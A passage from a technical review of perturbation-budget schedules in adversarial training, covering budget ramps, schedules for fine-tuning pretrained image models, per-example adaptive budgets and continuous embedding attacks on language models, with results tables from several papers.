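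The ranges widen quickly. If a layer adds up its inputs with weights whose absolute values sum to 3, a range of ±ε becomes ±3ε, and after five such layers it is ±243ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so an output score could appear to vary by 7.6 in either direction, enough to hide most differences between classes. Activation functions can narrow the ranges, but the calculation also lets every value reach its worst extreme independently, which may be impossible with any real image. Training therefore usually begins with a budget at or near zero, so that the network can learn to separate the classes and then adjust its weights to keep the ranges narrow as the budget grows.

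Liu and colleagues describe provable training methods in general as computationally intensive, unstable or limited to particular networks, and they study only PGD-based training. Their warm-up results therefore do not show how long a ramp should be in provable training.

### Choosing whether and how to ramp

A ramp is worth trying when a constant-budget run stays near chance accuracy, succeeds only at some learning rates, or uses a narrow network or an unusually large target budget. If the constant-budget run trains normally, the ramp is one more setting to tune, and any test of its benefit should also compare it with early stopping and slightly smaller constant budgets. To save computing time, delaying adversarial training saves more time than a gradual ramp that runs a full ten-step attack in every epoch.

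The successful ramps on CIFAR-10 lasted from 50 epochs to almost the whole run, so there is no standard length. A reasonable starting point is to raise the budget linearly, reach the target before the learning rate first drops, and keep the attack step size proportional to the current budget. Raising the target in stages also makes it easier to see at which budget training starts to fail.

The training loss is a poor guide to progress during a ramp because it can rise simply because the attack has become stronger. To choose which saved model to keep, it is better to attack a validation set after each epoch, using the budget from the final evaluation and the same attack settings every time. If the validation budget follows the ramp instead, an early model can look best because it faced a weaker attack.

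## Budget schedules when fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large set of images and trains it further on a smaller, more specific task. Most public pretrained networks have had no adversarial training, so a user who needs robustness has to train for it while the network learns the new task. A constant perturbation budget often makes this training fail, and raising the budget gradually helps far more than it does when training from scratch on CIFAR-10.

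Most of the evidence comes from work that Ngnawé and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned six networks on each of five datasets, with target perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The networks were two transformers (ViT and Swin), two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50), and CLIP versions of ViT and ConvNeXt. The datasets cover 257 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 196 car models, 120 dog breeds and 100 aircraft variants.

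Each run updated all the network's weights for 50 epochs against a seven-step Auto-PGD attack. The search for the learning rate and weight decay used only the constant budget, so tuning did not favor the schedule.

### How a constant budget delays learning

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a constant budget of 4/255, clean validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on everyday objects, about epoch 25 on cars and sometime after epoch 30 on aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never passed 5%.

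Ngnawé and colleagues found a correlation of more than 90% between the length of this delay and the loss of accuracy at the end of training. A model that begins to learn at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left, and by then the learning rate, which follows a cosine curve, has fallen well below its peak.

The correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the low accuracy, since a hard task or a large budget could produce both. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute. Training with the constant budget for much longer than 50 epochs would help settle this.

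### The schedule

Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first and then raise the budget slowly. If ε_g is the target and t is the epoch, the training budget is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\epsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. For a target of 4/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, then rises by 0.16/255 per epoch and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37. At epoch 25 it is (25 − 12)/(37 − 12) = 0.52 of the target, or about 2.1/255.

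Ngnawé and colleagues based both settings on measured delays. Swin on aircraft, their most severe failure, took 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final validation accuracy, so they kept the budget at zero for 12 epochs. Under a constant budget, learning began after an average of about 37 epochs, so they kept the budget below its target for that long. They used the same two values for every network, dataset and target.

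### Gains and losses

The table shows accuracies averaged over the six networks. Robust accuracy is against ten-step Auto-PGD at the target budget.

| Dataset | Target | Constant, clean | Constant, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 6.37% | 3.47% | 69.23% | 29.82% |
| Cars | 4/255 | 25.73% | 14.22% | 82.43% | 45.33% |
| Birds | 4/255 | 47.24% | 23.56% | 77.39% | 34.60% |
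| Dogs | 4/255 | 46.00% | 18.82% | 70.82% | 21.50% |
| Everyday objects | 4/255 | 65.42% | 43.00% | 81.02% | 48.93% |
| Aircraft | 8/255 | 2.58% | 1.77% | 64.83% | 20.52% |
| Cars | 8/255 | 4.65% | 2.50% | 77.25% | 28.45% |
| Birds | 8/255 | 19.45% | 5.26% | 70.16% | 17.44% |
| Dogs | 8/255 | 19.95% | 5.66% | 59.02% | 8.59% |
| Everyday objects | 8/255 | 50.37% | 25.67% | 75.48% | 33.55% |

The schedule raised both clean accuracy and expected robustness (the average accuracy over attack sizes up to the target) in all 30 combinations at both targets. The largest gains came where the constant budget had failed. For Swin on aircraft at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 7.70% to 73.80% and robust accuracy from 4.80% to 32.00%.

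At 4/255, the constant budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in nine of the 30 combinations, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. For Swin on dogs, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 61.89% to 72.70% but lowered robust accuracy from 26.89% to 24.32%. In that case, a user who expects every attack to use the full budget would do better with the constant budget.

All nine losses in robust accuracy were on dogs, birds or everyday objects, where the constant-budget model had a clean accuracy above 56%. When that model's clean accuracy was lower, the schedule also improved robust accuracy. This is similar to training from scratch, where increasing the budget gradually matters most when constant-budget training fails.

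Large gains in the two CLIP networks offset some of these losses in the averages. Four of the six networks lost robust accuracy on dogs at 4/255, but the average rose by 2.7 points because the CLIP version of ViT went from 3.29% to 20.87% and the CLIP version of ConvNeXt from 11.33% to 25.85%.

In the published results, the schedule improved robust accuracy at 8/255 in 27 of the 30 combinations, although the paper's text gives 28. Some of the resulting models are still weak. On dogs, average robust accuracy rose only from 5.66% to 8.59%.

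On ImageNette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, a constant budget of 4/255 already worked well. ConvNeXt reached 97.81% clean and 88.44% robust accuracy with it, compared with 99.29% and 88.23% with the schedule.

Paired t-tests over the 30 combinations gave very small p-values for all three measures. These somewhat overstate the certainty, because the combinations reuse the same six networks and five datasets, so the pairs are not independent. The tests support an average gain, but they do not show whether a half-point difference for one network is real.

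### Is it only a smaller average budget?

As with any ramp, part of the gain in clean accuracy could come from the lower average budget. Here the budget is zero for 12 epochs, rises for 25 and stays at the target for 13, so it averages half the target over the run.

A constant budget of 4/255 has the same average as a schedule that rises to 8/255, but in the published results the scheduled model had higher clean accuracy in 28 of the 30 combinations. For Swin on aircraft, clean accuracy was 7.70% with the constant budget and 69.20% with the schedule. The order of the budgets during training must therefore matter.

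Ngnawé and colleagues also tried training with a random budget at each epoch, which gives the same average budget as the schedule. On aircraft at 4/255, the CLIP version of ConvNeXt reached a clean accuracy of 3.10% with a constant budget, 7.10% with random budgets and 81.70% with the schedule. Swin reached 7.70%, 30.10% and 73.80%, respectively. On everyday objects, random budgets came much closer to the schedule, with Swin reaching 83.45% and 85.43%, respectively.

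Ngnawé and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training losses for Swin on cars at 4/255. With a constant budget, the loss under attack barely fell in the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stayed almost as high. With the schedule, the clean loss fell quickly while the loss under attack rose, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the budget grew, the loss under attack fell and the clean loss rose only slightly.

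By about epoch 37, the two runs had similar losses under attack, but the scheduled run had a much lower clean loss. Ngnawé and colleagues infer that the two runs settle in different local minima. The loss curves are consistent with this interpretation, but they come from a single network and dataset and do not show why the gradual schedule leads to the better minimum.

### Changing the start and end of the rise

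Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the epochs at which the budget starts and stops rising for Swin on cars. The next table gives some of their results. When the two epochs are equal, the budget jumps from zero to the target.

| Rise begins | Target reached | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant budget | – | 60.20% | 31.90% | 6.50% | 3.20% |
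| Epoch 0 | Epoch 12 | 67.70% | 40.20% | 36.20% | 10.50% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% | 75.40% | 19.90% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 5 | 64.20% | 29.50% | 4.20% | 2.40% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% | 74.80% | 26.00% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 83.00% | 47.30% | 78.10% | 26.60% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% | 78.00% | 23.50% |
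| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 84.80% | 35.80% | 81.10% | 16.60% |

An abrupt switch at epoch 12, after the network had spent those epochs learning the task, dropped validation accuracy back to its starting value, and it never recovered. Learning the task first is therefore not enough, and the budget also has to rise slowly. At 4/255, an equally abrupt switch at epoch 5 did about as well as the constant budget, but at 8/255 it failed.

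When Gupta and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, an abrupt switch did harm only after the learning rate had dropped. That is unlikely to explain the harm here, because a cosine learning rate is still near its peak at epoch 12 of 50.

A ramp that starts at epoch 0 also works if it is slow. A ramp that reached 8/255 at epoch 12 gave 36.20% clean accuracy, while one that took all 50 epochs gave 75.40%. Holding the budget at zero before the ramp improves results slightly more, mainly in clean accuracy.

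The time spent at the full budget affects robust accuracy. When the budget started rising at epoch 12 toward a target of 4/255, moving the end of the rise from epoch 30 to epoch 50 reduced robust accuracy from 47.30% to 35.80% and raised clean accuracy by less than two points. At both targets, ending the rise at epoch 30 gave higher robust accuracy than the standard setting, which raises the budget from epoch 12 to epoch 37, with almost the same clean accuracy.

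Small differences between these rows may mean little, because the paper's main results report different accuracies for the same network and dataset. At a constant 8/255, clean accuracy is 6.50% in these rows but 13.20% in the main results, and at 4/255, robust accuracy is 31.90% in these rows but 29.70% in the main results.

### An automatic start

Choosing T₁ in advance requires some idea of how fast the network will learn. An automatic version keeps the budget at zero until clean validation accuracy changes by no more than 2% over five epochs, then raises the budget linearly until the end of training.

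Ngnawé and colleagues tested this method on Swin and ConvNeXt with three datasets and both target budgets. The method prevented the failures that occurred with a constant budget, and its clean accuracy was within about two points of the fixed schedule's. For Swin on the aircraft dataset at 4/255, it reached 73.30% clean and 29.40% robust accuracy, compared with 73.80% and 32.00% for the fixed schedule.

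The schedule with the automatic start had lower robust accuracy than the fixed schedule in all 12 comparisons, by 2.2 to 7.4 points. This is probably because the budget reaches its target only when training ends. Reaching the target that late also lowered robust accuracy when the epochs were set by hand. Keeping the automatic start but finishing the rise at least ten epochs before training ends might recover much of the lost accuracy.

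### Results under AutoAttack

Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for Swin on two datasets, because each evaluation took at least four hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with five minutes or less for Auto-PGD.

| Dataset | Target | Constant, Auto-PGD | Constant, AutoAttack | Schedule, Auto-PGD | Schedule, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 4.80% | 3.30% | 32.00% | 31.40% |
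| Cars | 4/255 | 31.90% | 29.90% | 43.20% | 42.00% |
| Aircraft | 8/255 | 2.70% | 0.80% | 22.40% | 21.50% |
| Cars | 8/255 | 3.20% | 2.40% | 23.50% | 22.90% |

AutoAttack lowered the scheduled models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points and the constant-budget models' by up to 2.0, so a weak test does not explain the schedule's gains in these four cases. But the schedule led by more than ten points in all four, and AutoAttack could still reverse the order where the two methods are close. For ViT on everyday objects at 4/255, for example, robust accuracy was 41.64% with the constant budget and 41.69% with the schedule.

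### Starting from a robust network

Adversarially pretrained networks need a budget schedule much less. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned robust versions of ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 on the aircraft dataset with a constant budget of 4/255, and none of them collapsed.

| Robust network, aircraft at 4/255 | Constant, clean | Constant, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
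| ViT | 63.00% | 43.30% | 63.50% | 34.80% |
| Swin | 74.00% | 56.50% | 77.20% | 49.90% |
| ConvNeXt | 78.30% | 62.00% | 80.20% | 49.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.10% | 41.80% | 66.50% | 36.20% |

Each network gained up to 3.4 points in clean accuracy and lost 5.6 to 12.3 points in robust accuracy. A plausible explanation is that 12 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning erase some of the network's initial robustness. The tradeoff was better on everyday objects, where the robust ConvNeXt gained 2.7 points in clean accuracy and lost 0.2 points in robust accuracy.

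Expected robustness improved in many of these runs, but not all. It fell from 62.22% to 57.07% for the robust ConvNeXt on aircraft at 8/255.

When robustness at the full budget matters most, starting from a robust pretrained network also works better than using a schedule. On aircraft at 4/255, the ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule had 78.40% clean and 38.00% robust accuracy. The robust ConvNeXt with a constant budget had almost the same clean accuracy, 78.30%, and 62.00% robust accuracy. The schedule is mainly useful when no suitable robust network exists, which is common because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute.

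### Budgets for language models

Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether language models show the same delay. Recent methods for adversarially training language models use one budget for the whole run, but researchers have had to decide how to measure it.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Searching for the worst possible sequence of tokens is slow, so these methods perturb the embeddings instead, and the budget limits the l2 norm of the change to each embedding. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody can set the budget by asking whether a reader would notice the change.

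*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets the budget relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. If the average length is 2, for example, a relative budget of 0.05 lets the attack move each embedding by up to 0.1. The paper uses 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B.

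In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) varied the perturbation budget on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The training loss was a weighted average of the clean loss and the loss under attack. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence with a year later than a given one. Its score was the probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones.

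| Budget, share of mean embedding length | Attack weight | Rise in loss under attack | Year-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 0 | 1.642 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.559 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.554 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.442 |

A larger budget made the model more robust but worse at the year test. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% at a weight of 0.2 had almost the same effect as raising the weight to 0.5 at a budget of 5%, so the two settings were nearly interchangeable on this model. Accuracy on a second test, which involved choosing the correct name from two, stayed above 99% in every run, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

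Larger chat models can lose much more of their ordinary performance. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used an embedding budget of 0.05 to train six of them to refuse harmful requests. They measured ordinary performance by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model. With the standard method, this rate fell from 90.96% to 15.76% for Mistral-7B and from 91.14% to 77.07% for Qwen2.5-7B.

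Those drops reflect the whole training recipe, not just the budget. But Fu and Wang also varied the budget from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B and report that ordinary performance fell rapidly as the budget grew. Their method, which adds a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, was less sensitive to the budget. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that an upper bound on the error under attack shrinks as the budget grows. This bound covers only robustness, so it doesn't predict the loss in ordinary performance.

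Budgets for hidden activations, the values inside the network's later layers, are on yet another scale. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses an l2 budget of 6 at the embeddings and four later layers. On Qwen3-8B, harmful answers became rarer as the budget grew, with little further gain above 1. The paper reuses 6 for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B without retuning. Because the plateau concerns only harmful answers, larger budgets could still hurt ordinary performance, and a budget of 1 might give most of the protection with less of that risk.

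## Setting each example's budget by whether the attack succeeds

A per-example method gives every training image its own budget and revises it during training. Most of these methods increase an image's budget if the attack cannot make the model misclassify it, and decrease the budget if the attack succeeds. The original argument for this is that a constant budget of 8/255 is too large for some images because it reaches into another class.

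### Whether classes overlap at 8/255

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, claimed that no classifier can be robust at 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 image, because the allowed regions around images of different classes overlap. For example, they say that images of deer lie within 8/255 of one training photograph of a bird, although none of these deer images is in the training set. A classifier that predicts "bird" throughout the region around that photograph would misclassify any of them that appeared at test time.

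Two regions of radius 8/255 overlap only if the images at their centres differ by at most 16/255 in every value. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly 54/255, more than three times the distance at which their regions would touch. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is similar. So no CIFAR-10 test image is in the same situation as the deer in the example, and overlap can't explain why adversarially trained models lose accuracy on that test set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at this budget, but that current training methods fail to find one.

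Their measurement covers only the photographs in the dataset. The l-infinity distance depends on the single value that differs most, and two separate photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value. A large distance between them is therefore weak evidence about the class of the altered images in between, which are the ones an attack produces.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and asked people to label attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images, because some no longer match their original labels. This suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for perhaps one image in ten, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. But an image that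 people can no longer recognise as a bird does not necessarily look like a deer, so the result supports a weaker claim than the one about overlapping classes.

Balaji and colleagues illustrate their claim with ambiguous training images that they say change class at budgets of 8/255 and above, but they report no labelling study to confirm this. Smaller budgets therefore seem justified for a minority of CIFAR-10 images. A per-example budget might still help the other images, because the model has small margins on many of them during training, whatever their true class regions look like.

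### How instance-adaptive adversarial training works

The method stores a budget for each training image and revises it once per epoch, as follows:

1. Attack the image with a budget one step above the stored one. If the model still predicts the correct class, choose this larger budget.
2. If the attack succeeded, attack again with the stored budget. If the model now predicts the correct class, choose the stored budget.
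3. If that attack succeeded too, choose the budget one step below the stored one, without testing it.
4. Mix the chosen budget with the stored one, and store the result.
5. Attack the image with the new budget and train on the perturbed image. If the model misclassifies the image even without an attack, train on the clean image instead.

With s for the smoothing constant, the mixing in step 4 is

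$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{new}}=(1-s)\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{stored}}+s\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{chosen}}$$

Suppose an image has a stored budget of 8/255, the step is 2/255 and the smoothing constant is 0.1. If the attack fails at 10/255, the new budget is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10)/255 = 8.2/255. If the attack succeeds at 10/255 but fails at 8/255, the budget stays at 8/255. If it succeeds at both, the budget falls to (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6)/255 = 7.8/255.

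On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Balaji and colleagues used a step of 1.9/255 and a smoothing constant of 0.1, so an image's budget can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch and takes at least 16 epochs to go from 8/255 to 11/255. The average budget settled at around 11/255, larger than the usual constant budget. Some images had budgets well above this average, and others had budgets below 8/255.

The search adds a lot of computation to training. Ordinary adversarial training attacks each image once per epoch. This method uses one or two attacks to choose the budget and another in step 5, because the smoothed budget usually differs from the ones already tested. With ten-step PGD, each image needs 20 or 30 attack steps instead of 10. The rule in step 3 avoids a further attack, but it may choose a budget at which the attack would still succeed.

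A budget stops moving when the attack fails at the stored value and succeeds one step above it, so it follows the image's margin on the current model, as far as PGD can measure it. Balaji and colleagues found that images with small budgets tended to look ambiguous, but a clear image also gets a small budget if the model is weak there. The training attack on that image then becomes milder, so training does less to improve the model there. The budget can also end up too large, because it rises when the attack fails, even if gradient masking caused the failure.

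### Why the method needs a warm-up

At the start of training, the network's predictions are random and almost every attack succeeds, so the budgets shrink quickly. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues first train with a constant budget of 8/255, for 5 epochs with a ResNet-18 and 10 with a WideResNet-32-10. Unlike the ramps used in training from scratch, this warm-up starts at the full conventional budget.

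The next table shows its effect. Robust accuracy is against 1,000-step PGD with two random restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | No warm-up, clean | No warm-up, robust | Warm-up, clean | Warm-up, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.62% | 38.08% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.62% | 41.11% | 90.67% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68.34% | 13.30% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
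| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 75.48% | 13.71% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, warming up for ten of the 110 epochs raised robust accuracy by more than ten points. The slow budget updates probably explain much of this gain, since a budget that falls by 4/255 early in training needs at least 21 epochs to recover. The final budgets therefore depend on how training began as well as on the images. Changing the length of the warm-up is another way to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

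### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Balaji and colleagues compared their method with ordinary adversarial training at a constant 8/255, using the same 1,000-step attack.

| Dataset and network | Constant, clean | Constant, robust | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 42.36% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 44.84% | 91.34% | 46.54% |
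| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 19.91% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 25.49% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gained 4.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.2 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gained 8.8 points and lost 2.8. The loss on CIFAR-100 is a seventh of the constant-budget model's robust accuracy, though Balaji and colleagues describe it as marginal.

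On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet improved on both measures, although the paper gives two values for its clean accuracy. The main results list 91.34%, while the warm-up comparison and a comparison with another method list 90.67% for what appears to be the same model, with identical accuracies under attack. Clean accuracy therefore rose by either 4.5 or 3.8 points.

Against transferred attacks, with perturbations from a second copy trained in the same way, this model's accuracy was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for ordinary adversarial training. The direct attack ranks the two models in the opposite order, but the results do not conflict, because the direct attack is still the stronger test of both models.

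A constant budget below 8/255 would also have raised clean accuracy. To account for this, Balaji and colleagues trained constant-budget models at every multiple of 1/255 up to 8/255 and plotted the fixed-budget frontier. Their adaptive models lie above this frontier on both datasets, with and without the warm-up.

The individual budgets may not be the reason the adaptive models beat the frontier. Those models also trained on clean versions of the images they misclassified, and the constant-budget models did not. That difference alone could raise clean accuracy, and the paper's ablations don't test it because they vary only the warm-up. Training a constant-budget model with the same rule for misclassified images would separate the two effects.

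The adaptive models did well on corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, which they had not seen in training. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on 19 kinds of corruption was 72.71% after ordinary training, 73.73% after constant-budget adversarial training and 78.82% after adaptive-budget adversarial training.

Balaji and colleagues also compared their method with mixup adversarial training, which trains on blends of images. On CIFAR-10, the two ResNet-18 models were almost equally robust to ten-step PGD, with 43.08% accuracy for the adaptive model and 42.60% for the mixup model. Against 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 41.16% for the adaptive model and 38.49% for the mixup model, a difference that the ten-step attack was too weak to show. The paper predates AutoAttack, so the adaptive models were not tested against it either.

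### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used a constant budget of 16/255 for the baseline and for the warm-up, which lasted the first 30 of 110 epochs. To save time, the search for each budget used ten PGD steps instead of the 30 used in training, and no budget could fall below 4/255. Training a ResNet-50 still took 92 hours on 64 V100 GPUs.

| Network | Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
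|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Constant 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| ResNet-50 | Adaptive | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |
| ResNet-152 | Constant 16/255 | 57.26% | 56.77% | 54.75% | 49.86% | 40.40% |
| ResNet-152 | Adaptive | 67.44% | 65.97% | 59.28% | 45.01% | 27.85% |

The attack had to make the model predict one particular wrong class, chosen at random from the other 999. This is much harder than causing just any error, which is why a 4/255 attack hardly lowers the baseline's accuracy. These figures therefore can't be compared with ordinary robust accuracies on ImageNet.

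With adaptive budgets, the ResNet-50 gained 11.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 13.1 points at 16/255. The two accuracy curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255. Expected robustness, averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 16/255, is 49.7% for the adaptive model and 47.0% for the baseline, so the adaptive model is slightly ahead if all sizes are equally likely. The baseline is the better choice against attacks at the full 16/255.

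A smaller average perturbation budget alone would produce the same pattern. Balaji and colleagues trained no constant-budget ImageNet model at 4/255, 8/255 or 12/255, so their results do not show whether the method beats the frontier on this dataset. The most useful missing run would be a constant 8/255, which would take less compute than the adaptive one.

The advantage on corrupted photographs was also smaller here. On a commonly used error score where lower is better, the ResNet-50 improved from 95.48 with the constant budget to 85.21 with adaptive budgets, but ordinary training did better than both, at 76.69.

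### Raising the budget during a single attack

The budget can also grow within one attack, so it does not need to be stored. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used this approach in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, with a different measure of perturbation size, the Wasserstein distance. It treats the brightness of an image as material and measures how much of it an attack moves, and how far. A budget of 0.1 lets the attack move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

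During training on CIFAR-10, the attack starts with a budget of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.5 after every five PGD iterations. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or after 50 iterations, when the budget has reached 0.38. For example, if the model misclassifies an image during the fourth group of five iterations, the budget for that image is 0.01 × 1.5³, or about 0.034. On MNIST, the attack starts with a budget of 0.1 and multiplies it by 1.4 each time, to a maximum of about 2.1.

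Wong and colleagues wanted to avoid a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in accuracy just above the training budget. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a budget of 0.3, has such a drop. Increasing the budget lets training continue past any single threshold on images where the attack still fails. The attack also stops at its first success, so it doesn't push an easily misclassified image deep into another class.

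This takes only one attack per image, and the attack stops early on fragile images. In instance-adaptive training, once an image's budget has settled, the attack usually stays just inside the decision boundary. When a growing attack succeeds, it ends just outside the boundary, so the model trains on an image it misclassifies.

With this training, a CIFAR-10 network had 80.7% clean accuracy and 76% accuracy under a Wasserstein attack with a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.7% and 3% for an ordinary network. Wong and colleagues did not train a model with a constant Wasserstein budget, so the benefit of the growing budget is unknown. They also did not try the schedule with an l-infinity budget.

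### Customized Adversarial Training and softer labels

Customized Adversarial Training, the method introduced in *CAT*, changes each image's label along with its budget. It raises the budget in small steps for as long as the model resists the attack, up to a maximum. The larger the budget, the less certain the training label becomes:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

Here yᵢ puts all the probability on the correct class, u is a random set of class probabilities and c controls the strength of the smoothing. If c is 10 and an image has a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, yᵢ has a weight of about 0.69 and u has the other 0.31. At a budget of 2/255, the weight on yᵢ is 0.92.

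The rule gives the softest labels to the images with the largest budgets, because an image moved far from the original may no longer deserve a fully confident label. But these are also the images on which the model best resists attacks. If images with large budgets are the clear ones, as Balaji and colleagues argue, their labels should need the least softening for a given size of perturbation.

Softer labels also make the evaluation harder to trust, because they change the confidence scores that a cross-entropy attack uses. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) re-ran the method in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* and measured 66.11% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 16.76% against AutoAttack.

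### Controlling how far past the boundary an example goes

Ye and colleagues suspect that methods like Customized Adversarial Training fail against stronger attacks because their training examples barely cross the decision boundary. They instead have each example cross by a set amount. Their method runs one PGD attack at the largest allowed budget, then searches the line between the clean and attacked images for the point where the most likely wrong class leads the correct class by a threshold, such as 0.05 in predicted probability.

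A binary search finds this point approximately. Suppose the maximum budget is 8/255 and the prediction passes the threshold 60% of the way along the line. The search tries 50%, which is short of the threshold, then 75% and 62.5%, which are both past it. It stops there, and the image gets a perturbation of 0.625 × 8/255, or 5/255. The three trials need only forward passes. On CIFAR-10, training took 3.06 minutes per epoch instead of 2.89, about 6% longer. Instance-adaptive training needs one or two extra attacks per image.

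The shortcut relies on a shortened attack being about as strong as a new attack at the smaller budget. Ye and colleagues computed the ratios between the two attacks' losses on three datasets and found that most were close to 1.

The method is designed for datasets with few labels. In the CIFAR-10 tests, only 4,000 training images had labels, and an ordinary network supplied class probabilities for the rest. The maximum budget either stayed at 8/255, rose linearly to 8/255 over 60 epochs, or rose to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then dropped back to 8/255. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

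| Maximum budget | Shortened attacks | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 8/255 | No | 82.65% | 50.68% |
| Constant 8/255 | Yes | 82.78% | 50.90% |
| Rise to 8/255 | No | 83.28% | 50.66% |
| Rise to 8/255 | Yes | 83.85% | 50.52% |
| Rise to 10/255, then 8/255 | No | 82.54% | 50.85% |
| Rise to 10/255, then 8/255 | Yes | 83.31% | 51.21% |

With a constant maximum, choosing a perturbation size for each image raised clean accuracy by 0.13 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.22 points. The standard deviations between runs were 0.13 to 0.25 points, so both gains could be noise. When the maximum rose to 10/255, the gains were 0.77 and 0.36 points, which are more convincing but still small.

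The training loss combines the shortened examples with the full-strength originals, using an adjustable weight. Putting more weight on the shortened examples raised clean accuracy and accuracy against 20-step PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when they had 40% of the weight. This supports the suspicion that training on mild examples improves robustness to PGD more than robustness to stronger attacks.

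With all labels available, adding the method to TRADES raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.59% to 84.65% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.63% to 50.99%. That run also used the rise to 10/255, so not all of the improvement came from the individual perturbation sizes.

### Calibration networks and class-wise budgets

When the model in training sets its own budgets, its weaknesses affect how hard it trains on each image. The data-adaptive adversarial training in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yang and Xu, 2022) also uses a calibration network, trained in advance on clean images, to help set each image's budget. The method aims to stop the attack before the image moves too far towards another class.

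An ordinary network learns the classes well from clean images, but small perturbations can change its prediction while people still see the original object. If it is used for calibration, the resulting budget may therefore be too small for the image.

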